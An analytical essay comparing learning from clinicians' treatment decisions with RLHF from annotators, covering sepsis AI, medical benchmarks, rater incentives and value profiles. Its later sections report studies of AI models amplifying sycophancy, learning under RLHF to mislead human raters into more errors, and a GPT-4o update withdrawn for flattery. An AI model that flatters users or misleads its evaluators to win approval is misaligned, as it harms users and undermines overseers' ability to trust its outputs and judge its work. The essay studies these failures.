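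The AI Clinician is the best-known attempt to improve on intensive-care doctors in this way. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues describe a system that sorts patients into 750 states and chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses to maximise survival at 90 days. Deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses it recommends. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues objected that in most of their own runs, a policy of giving no drugs appeared to beat the doctors. The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the estimate for this policy uses only patients who received no drugs, who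 were the healthiest. That explains the result, but it also shows how badly such estimates can mislead. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) also notes that a policy of never treating critically ill patients could score well. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) reports another criticism from 2019, that the method may recommend dangerous treatments because rare ones can have high but unreliable estimated values. The developers had tried to prevent this by allowing only treatments that doctors gave fairly often, but in 237 of the 750 states, no more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. The developers said that the system was nowhere near ready to recommend doses directly to patients, and *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a recent review of sepsis treatment, says that such methods still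 need testing on new patients before hospitals use them.

Limiting the system to common treatments, like the zeros in the table, rules out some dangerous mistakes but also any good treatment that doctors rarely give. If hardly any doctor has tried the best treatment, old records can't show that it is best, and somebody has to run a trial.

### Have systems already passed clinicians?

Language models do very well when experts grade their answers. A 2025 study by Brodeur and colleagues compared an OpenAI model with physicians on diagnosis and treatment decisions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues cite it as evidence that language models sometimes surpass people on complex tasks. In OpenAI's 2025 work on HealthBench, physicians could improve on answers from the September 2024 models but not on answers from the April 2025 models. Models have improved further since then.

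Both studies give good reason to think that AI can answer many medical questions at least as well as doctors. But HealthBench scores an answer by criteria that physicians wrote, so a model can beat physicians on it only by meeting physicians' standards more completely. If those standards contain a shared mistake, a model may score higher by repeating the mistake more reliably. Answering questions thoroughly is also only part of a doctor's job.

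Evidence about patients is scarcer, and most of it concerns doctors who use AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, without raising more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, AI support reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

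The trial is much stronger evidence than a set of graded answers, because it assigned women to groups at random and later diagnoses revealed some of the cancers that screening had missed. It supports using AI with radiologists, but it didn't test AI reading mammograms alone. Finding more cancers at screening also doesn't by itself show that fewer women will die of the disease.

In sepsis, results depend heavily on the system. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of an early-warning system called TREWS that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. When clinicians acted on an alert within three hours, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they did not. Earlier treatment might explain the difference, but the alerts clinicians acted on were not chosen at random, and wards that respond quickly may also give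 better care in other ways. In an independent test, another widely used system, the Epic Sepsis Model, identified only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

The early-warning systems also have an easier task than the AI Clinician. They flag patients for a doctor to look at, and the doctor decides what to do.

### Who can judge a system better than its judges?

Suppose annotators share a misconception that makes them wrong about the same 20% of yes-or-no questions. A system that is always right will agree with them 80% of the time, while one that has learned the misconception perfectly will agree 100% of the time. If the annotators are the only judges, they will rate the less accurate system higher.

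Comparing supervisors with each other doesn't solve this. Li and Cai prove that disagreements between supervisors show how their errors differ, but not the error they have in common. They construct two situations in which all the supervisors' labels are identical, but training on one supervisor's labels helps in the first and does harm in the second. No method can tell the two situations apart better than chance, however much unlabelled data it has.

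A system may surpass its teachers without anyone being able to confirm it. Goldberg proposed modelling experts for cases where nobody has the right answers, but could only show that the method worked for patients who already had a diagnosis. Burns and colleagues could measure the performance gap recovered (PGR) only because they had kept the true labels.

People can't reliably judge their own decisions from experience either. Dawes gives the example of an admissions officer who feels vindicated when the students they chose do well, even though the course itself helped those students succeed. Doctors can make the same mistake, because they see how their patients did with the chosen treatment but not how they would have done with another.

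The judge needs something the teachers lacked when they gave their verdicts, which may be a later fact, like the cancers that appeared between screenings, or more time and information. People can also judge some work they couldn't have produced. Checking a proof, for example, is often easier than finding one. Burns and colleagues mention methods that build on this, such as having one model criticise another's answer or break a problem into parts a person can check. These methods should help most when the criticism points to something the person can verify, because a persuasive criticism that nobody can verify only gives the annotator another confident text to judge.

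A few trustworthy labels can also be very useful. In Li and Cai's linear setting, the number of labels needed to choose well among weak supervisors depends on how many ways of combining the supervisors remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation. Developers could therefore spend a lot on a few careful judgements and use them to decide which cheap ones to trust.

### Imitate, surpass or defer

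Imitation makes most sense when nobody can check the results and the teachers are reasonably good. It can still improve on the teachers modestly, as when averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.35 without any new information. Its risks are familiar, because the system will mostly do what people already do.

But copying experts isn't automatically safe. A system that prescribes each treatment as often as doctors do, but has no record of what they heard through a stethoscope, will give treatments to the wrong patients. It will also copy any harmful habit that all the doctors share, and may follow it more consistently than they do.

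Surpassing the teacher is a sensible aim when an independent check exists and mistakes do little harm. For example, a program that fails its tests can be discarded, and the model can try again. The case is also strong when experts are clearly doing badly, as in the Hodgkin's disease example, because refusing to improve on them harms patients too. It is weakest when the only evidence of improvement is the score the system trained on.

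**Deferring to a human** can combine the strengths of the human and the system, but it doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a system is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a doctor on 80%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 26 questions out of 100, and the system is right on 18 of those. If the system always defers to the doctor, the pair does no better than the doctor alone.

Dawes saw something like this happen when a veterans' hospital tried the formula for telling psychosis from neurosis, then dropped it because it made obvious errors. He knew of no clinician who had done better overall. People easily remember a machine's absurd mistake and forget many ordinary human ones. Doctors can also accept recommendations they ought to question. When they had the final say over places in the programme that used medical costs to measure need, they corrected little of the algorithm's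 bias.

Even so, Goldberg went too far in suggesting that it would rarely, if ever, be worth keeping a person whom a model could replace. The psychologists and the models had the same 11 scores. Dawes is more careful, and claims only that clinical judgement has never beaten statistical prediction when both use the same recorded information. A doctor at the bedside often has more information than the chart records. In the earlier example of 100 patients with identical charts, giving everyone fluid led to 22 deaths. A doctor who listened to the patients' lungs and withheld fluid from the 25 who had fluid there would reduce the deaths to 14.

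Deference therefore works best when the person has a specific reason to overrule the system, which the hospital could ask for on a form. "I can hear fluid in the lungs" is a good reason, and it gives the hospital a fact to record. "I wouldn't have done that" is much weaker, because a system that is better than its teachers will sometimes do things they wouldn't have done. Hospitals could record both kinds of reason with the patient's outcome, and learn which doctors tend to be right when they object, and on which subjects.

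Developers can make this choice separately for each task. They could use a small b for code that a test suite will check and a large b for advice to someone in distress. A hospital could keep a sepsis policy close to its doctors' usual doses and let it depart from them only in a trial that measures how patients do.

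## Where does the analogy break?

Some lessons from the clinic don't apply to RLHF because doctors and annotators do different jobs, even though the same equation can describe their choices. A doctor who chooses a dose sees what happens to the patient and may have to justify the choice to a family, a colleague or a court, while an annotator choosing between two answers clicks a button and gets the next pair.

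### Acting and judging

Revealed preference theory is most convincing when people have a stake in what they choose. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between asking "what do I want?" and asking "is X better than Y?" A treatment decision is closer to the first question, and an annotator's comparison is an example of the second.

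A doctor's own stake can also distort the choice. Suppose a head scan does slightly more harm than good for a certain kind of patient, so its value to them is −1, but the doctor fears a lawsuit and values the protection at +2. The total is +1, so a Boltzmann-rational doctor with a β of 1 orders the scan for 73% of these patients. A doctor who considered only the patient's interests would order it for 27%. A learner that assumes doctors think only of their patients will wrongly conclude that the scan does more good than harm.

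An annotator usually gains nothing from one answer beating another, but does gain from finishing quickly. Suppose a company pays 50 cents per comparison. Careful reading takes five minutes and identifies the better answer 85% of the time, while skimming takes one minute and identifies it 65% of the time. The careful annotator earns $6 an hour and the skimmer earns $30. Casper and colleagues warn that paying per example encourages annotators to cut corners, and that knowledge workers increasingly use chatbots to do their tasks.

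Someone who skims notices length, layout and a confident tone first, so many of the errors will be in the same direction. If skimming only added random error, the reward model would learn a smaller gap between the two answers (0.62 instead of 1.73) but still rank them correctly.

| Source of distortion | Whom it affects | What a learner may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of lawsuits | Clinicians | Extra tests are good for patients |
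| Billing | Clinicians | Better-paid procedures are good for patients |
| Habit | Clinicians | The usual treatment is better than the alternatives |
| Pay per item | Annotators | Answers that look good at a glance are good |
| Written instructions | Annotators | Users want whatever the company asked for |
| Fatigue | Annotators | Good and bad answers differ less than they do |

There is some evidence about the relative size of the clinical distortions. A 2019 study by Cutler and colleagues found that physicians' beliefs about appropriate treatment predicted regional differences in healthcare spending better than financial incentives or patients' preferences. This suggests that habit and belief matter more than money in explaining differences between regions, but a payment rule that raised spending equally everywhere would not show up in such a comparison. For annotators, Lambert and colleagues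 listed some basic questions as open in 2023, including whether workers follow their instructions or their own values, and whether labelling many examples in a row changes their preferences.

A clinician who repeatedly puts effort into something, such as sitting with a patient to avoid using a sedative, gives fairly good evidence of caring about it. In RLHF, an annotator can prefer the caring answer without any such effort, so the preference is weaker evidence of what they care about. Telling aims from errors is equally hard in both settings, because the learner can mistake a person's private motive for a fact about what is good.

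RLHF developers set the working conditions that distort annotators' choices, so they can change them, for example by paying by the hour or adding questions with known answers. Hospitals have less control over what distorts clinicians' choices, because they cannot remove the threat of lawsuits.

### Whose wishes count?

Both methods learn from people who act on someone else's behalf. A clinician acts for a patient, and an annotator stands in for users while following a company's guidelines.

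*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-year-old boy who is shorter than about 90% of boys his age, with no known medical cause. Two years of daily growth-hormone injections might add a little height or none. The boy may think even two centimetres would be worth the injections, his doctor may disagree, and the insurer and the drug company have their own interests. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the case, it argued for the hormone in the role of the doctor and against it in the role of the insurer (JournalFeed, *Medical AI*). Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that Isaac Kohane, one of the researchers, has used a similar demonstration to argue that medical AI is not neutral.

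In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) try to measure the values behind such advice. They wrote 50 medical dilemmas with the help of a language model, and physicians reviewed each one. Every dilemma offers two reasonable recommendations that favour different values. The four values are autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (fairness to others). In one case, holding a psychiatric patient against their will favours beneficence and nonmaleficence, while letting the patient leave favours autonomy and justice.

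Their method is a small version of clinical reward inference:

1. Tag each recommendation as promoting (+1), violating (−1) or neutral (0) towards each value.
2. Subtract the second recommendation's tags from the first's. This gives a difference Δ for each value.
3. Find the weights w that best predict the choices, using P(first) = σ(w<sub>1</sub>Δ<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>Δ<sub>2</sub> + w<sub>3</sub>Δ<sub>3</sub> + w<sub>4</sub>Δ<sub>4</sub>).
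4. Convert the four weights into shares that add up to 100%.

Suppose that the weights are 1 for autonomy, 0.5 for beneficence, 0.4 for nonmaleficence and 0.3 for justice, and that the psychiatric options differ by one point on each value. The sum for holding the patient is 0.5 + 0.4 − 1 − 0.3 = −0.4, so the model predicts that 40% of physicians will choose it.

Twenty-five physicians answered all 50 cases, and in 24 of them neither recommendation got more than 70% of the votes. Twelve language models, mostly from around the end of 2025, answered each case ten times. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and its answers varied no more on the cases that divided the physicians. Autonomy made up 43.7% of the physicians' combined weights. Eight models had profiles within the range of individual physicians, but the other four gave autonomy only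 6.1% to 12.8%.

The profiles are less certain. When eight other physicians retagged the recommendations, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of the tags. Most disagreements were over whether a recommendation affected a value at all, rather than in which direction. The new tags hardly changed which models were closest to the physicians, but the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only 2 of the 12 models. Physicians can therefore disagree about how a decision affects autonomy even when they agree on how much autonomy matters, and a learner has to settle the first question before it can infer anything about the second.

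The physicians were also answering a survey, with no patient in front of them. They spent about an hour on 50 dilemmas, or a little over a minute on each. In this respect they were in the same position as annotators, and Chandak and colleagues cite earlier evidence that physicians' stated priorities can differ from their decisions in practice.

Medicine also has ways of asking patients directly, which Yu and colleagues review. In the *standard gamble*, a patient imagines choosing between living with a condition for certain and accepting a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills. The interviewer varies p until the patient has no preference. If that happens at 90%, the condition has a value of 0.9 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). The patient judges how bad the condition is, and medical data can supply the chances of getting it, so this method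 separates two factors that were combined in the decision of the doctor who gave antibiotics at a 13% risk of pneumonia. But the answers depend on how the interviewer words the question, and a group's average may be wrong for any one patient.

In RLHF, annotators are further removed from users than clinicians are from patients. Companies usually give annotators detailed instructions about which values to prioritise, and OpenAI starts from a document it calls the Model Spec, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The better annotators follow such instructions, the more the reward model reflects the company's priorities. A patient can object to a clinician's choice or see another doctor, but annotators never meet the users. Evidence that clinicians' choices reflect their patients' wishes would therefore be weak evidence that annotators' choices reflect users' wishes.

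However, written guidelines are easier to inspect and criticise than the habits of a thousand doctors. A paper led by Kohane similarly proposes labels that disclose which values a clinical AI tool favours, according to the University of Minnesota Consortium's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* In both fields, a learner may predict its teachers perfectly and still have learned the wrong person's wishes.

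### Questions that no later event settles

Researchers could measure radiologists' skill because some of the patients the radiologists sent home came back with pneumonia. Later events have also helped researchers assess psychiatrists. Jafari and colleagues cite a review of many studies in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. If researchers hadn't known what happened to the patients later, those predictions might still look like expertise.

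No event like a patient's return visit shows whether a chat model was warm enough towards a distressed person, or whether it should have mentioned that it was an AI. A trial could compare what happened to users who got different kinds of reply, but somebody would first have to decide which outcomes count and how to weigh them against each other. There is therefore less reason to hope that developers could correct annotators' judgements about conduct the way return visits make it possible to correct radiologists' judgements.

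One reply is that medicine also has many questions that a known outcome doesn't settle. Suppose a patient with advanced cancer declines another round of chemotherapy and dies at home two months sooner. The date of death doesn't settle whether the doctor was right to support the decision, but a reward function based on survival would count the case as a failure.

Even a simple formula can raise both kinds of question. Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys work from a blood test. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the estimate if the patient was Black. Yu and colleagues explain that the adjustment was meant to bring the estimate closer to the result of a more laborious direct measurement. Major hospitals objected, partly because the adjustment could delay Black patients' access to transplants. The direct measurement can show which formula is more accurate, but it can't show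 how much accuracy to give up for fairness. A national task force eventually recommended a new formula that doesn't use race.

I think this reply is right, and it means the line falls between kinds of question rather than between medicine and RLHF. Some RLHF questions have checkable answers, such as whether code runs, and some medical questions can't be answered by any test result. Evidence about radiologists is a good guide to annotators who judge facts, but end-of-life care is a better comparison for annotators who judge conduct.

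End-of-life care relies more on procedure than on outcomes. Doctors ask patients what they want, discuss difficult cases with colleagues and accept that a patient may seek a second opinion. Chandak and colleagues point out that a language model used by patients has no equivalent safeguards. If physicians split 55 to 45 on a question and a model always gives the same answer, patients who rely on it also lose some of the variety they would find by asking several doctors. Consulting several models might restore that variety, but someone would have to choose the models and decide how to combine their advice.

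### Raters who change with the system

A patient's chart from 2015 stays the same whatever algorithm learns from it. Annotators and users read what the model writes, so training on their approval can go wrong in several ways that training on archived charts can't.

Even raters who never change can push a model towards flattery. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study prompts in which the user believes something false. Suppose annotators choose an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects the mistake 62% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then scores agreement 0.5 higher. If the reference policy agrees with the user 30% of the time and all answers of the same kind get the same score, the formula for training with a penalty of strength b gives a new rate of

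0.3e<sup>0.5/b</sup> / (0.3e<sup>0.5/b</sup> + 0.7).

Lowering b from 1 to 0.25 raises the model's rate of agreement with the false belief from 41% to 76%, so a modest preference among annotators becomes the model's usual behaviour.

How often annotators prefer agreement doesn't fully predict the result, because the average score depends on the log-odds of their preferences. Suppose annotators favour agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be outrageous. The nine mild preferences contribute 9 × 0.405 = 3.65 and the strong one contributes −4.60. The total is negative, so correction gets the higher average score.

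To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the top-scoring answer from a larger set increased flattery on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. Training on approval therefore makes a model more flattering on a substantial share of questions where the user is mistaken, but not on all of them.

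They also derive the smallest correction that would stop the increase. In the example, this correction subtracts 0.5 from the score of any answer that endorses the false belief. Developers would need a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the endorsement, and a model could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

A model can also make its raters less accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training raised people's error rate in judging a model's answers from 42.9% to 58.5% on questions and from 31.3% to 45.7% on computer programs. The answers had become more convincing without becoming more correct. When the researchers trained on a more accurate reward, the answers did become more correct, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. These are older models, but the result matters for any plan to measure annotators' errors and correct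 for them, because an error rate measured before training may be outdated afterwards.

Flattery can also change what users think of their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. In posts where an online community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

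The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chat model that either flattered them or didn't. Those who talked to the flattering model were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In the 2025 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues reported that participants rated the flattering responses 9% higher in quality.

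A high rating at the end of such a conversation is hard to interpret because the conversation has changed the person giving it. The experiments measured intentions straight after one exchange, so they don't show how long the effect lasts or whether people later behaved differently towards the friend or partner. In a separate experiment, people were affected just as much when they were told the advice came from an AI, so labelling the source is unlikely to protect raters.

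*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studies models trained to be persuasive. It used language models in place of the people being persuaded, so it is weaker evidence about human raters than the experiments with real participants.

These experiments didn't train a model on the ratings they collected, but OpenAI did something similar in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions as an extra reward. Some testers thought the new model seemed slightly "off", but according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, good ratings from a trial with users persuaded the company to release it anyway. Users soon complained about the flattery, and OpenAI withdrew the update. The trial users' approval had contributed to the failure. Willison (2025) also highlights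 the company's view that its changes had together weakened its main reward signal.

Clinical tools can also affect their own future data. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would go into shock without early treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and only 10 go into shock, so the new records show a 10% risk for patients like these. If the hospital retrains the system on those records and sends alerts only when the predicted risk is above 20%, the system will stop flagging these patients, and about 30 in every 100 will go into shock again. Yu and colleagues recommend periodic retraining to keep up with changes in medical practice, but here retraining would cause the harm unless the system accounted for the treatment its own alerts had prompted.

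The contrast between fixed charts and changing annotators holds only until a hospital starts using the system. After that, an alert may change how doctors treat a patient, but persuasive wording can't directly change the patient's lactate level. A tool trained on patients' outcomes can still learn from misleading records, but it can't improve a blood test by flattering doctors. If a hospital instead trained a tool on how often doctors accepted its advice, the tool could learn to win their approval without giving better advice, as a chatbot trained on human ratings can.

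Methods for modelling raters' errors still apply to RLHF, but developers have to estimate the errors again as the model changes. Clinical studies of old records don't show how often developers need to do this.

### New questions and chosen raters

Unlike a researcher working from a doctor's old charts, developers can question the people whose judgments they are learning from. Asking annotators questions removes some of the ambiguity that makes clinical reward inference hard.

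The doctor who starts antibiotics at a 13% risk of pneumonia may either strongly dislike missing cases or overestimate the risk. To find out which, a researcher could describe a new patient and state that the chance of pneumonia is 30%. A doctor with the strong dislike would treat this patient, while one who only overestimates risks, and thinks missing a case is as bad as treating unnecessarily, would not.

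The test assumes that the doctor believes the stated figure and would act the same way with a real patient. The proof that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's aims still holds, because it covers every situation anyone could devise. But if we make a few ordinary assumptions about people, a well-chosen question can rule out explanations that a million charts would leave open. Warnings about identifiability based on fixed charts are therefore somewhat too pessimistic for RLHF.

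Developers already choose what to ask annotators to some extent. Casper and colleagues describe collecting comparisons where the reward model is uncertain, or where someone has tried to make the system fail. These comparisons should use annotators' time better than random pairs, although a model's estimate of its own uncertainty can be unreliable. The choice of comparisons also affects what the system learns when annotators disagree. In the earlier example of three responses to a risky question, the winner depended on whether a refusal was among the options.

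Choosing the raters gives developers even more influence. InstructGPT's developers used about 40 contractors, selected partly for agreement with the researchers' judgements. Suppose 60% of applicants share the researchers' view of when a model should refuse, and 90% of them pass the screening test, compared with 50% of the other applicants. Then 73% of the people hired share the researchers' view. Their agreement would be partly a result of the screening test, which makes it weaker evidence for that view.

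Developers can also use this freedom to reduce bias. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts favour agreement more, because they share any mistake in the prompt. If so, having someone else rate the answers might reduce the flattery that the reward model learns. A company could test this within weeks by randomly assigning prompts to be rated by their own writers or by strangers. A hospital can't run this test on past treatment decisions, because it can't change which doctor made them.

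### Physicians as annotators

The two sides of the analogy overlap when a company hires physicians to rate a medical chatbot, as happened with HealthBench and the three psychiatrists. In most respects these physicians are annotators, so what we know about clinicians doesn't apply to them without adjustment.

A psychiatrist treating a patient can notice posture and expression, draw on months of history, and change course at the next appointment. Jafari and colleagues note that a psychiatrist rating a chatbot has only an isolated piece of text. The effects of a reply may also not appear until months or years after the rating. Professional guidelines are of limited help because they are meant for continuing care rather than for judging a single message. The psychiatrist also has to use the company's rating scale, has no patient who can object, and reads answers from a model that may already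 have trained on other physicians' approval.

The physicians' training does carry over, and so do their disagreements. In trials of the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, agreement between clinicians ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the condition, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those clinicians were assessing actual patients, and psychiatrists would probably not agree more about a paragraph of text.

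Physicians' habits may also have more influence when they rate a model's answers than when they treat patients in a hospital. Jafari and colleagues cite evidence that about 1,000 carefully chosen examples can be enough to adapt a model to a specialist field. Through ratings, a psychiatrist's caution could reach beyond the patients who come to the clinic and help determine how a chatbot answers everyone who asks about suicide.

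A hospital could bring the two roles closer by asking doctors to rate draft replies to their own patients. The doctor would know the patient's history, be responsible for the reply that was sent, and could find out later whether it had helped. The patient could say whether the reply reflected what they wanted. But if the hospital trained the system on those ratings, later drafts would increasingly be ones that doctors tend to approve. The hospital would need to keep checking patients' results separately, since a busy doctor might approve a convincing draft without noticing it was wrong.
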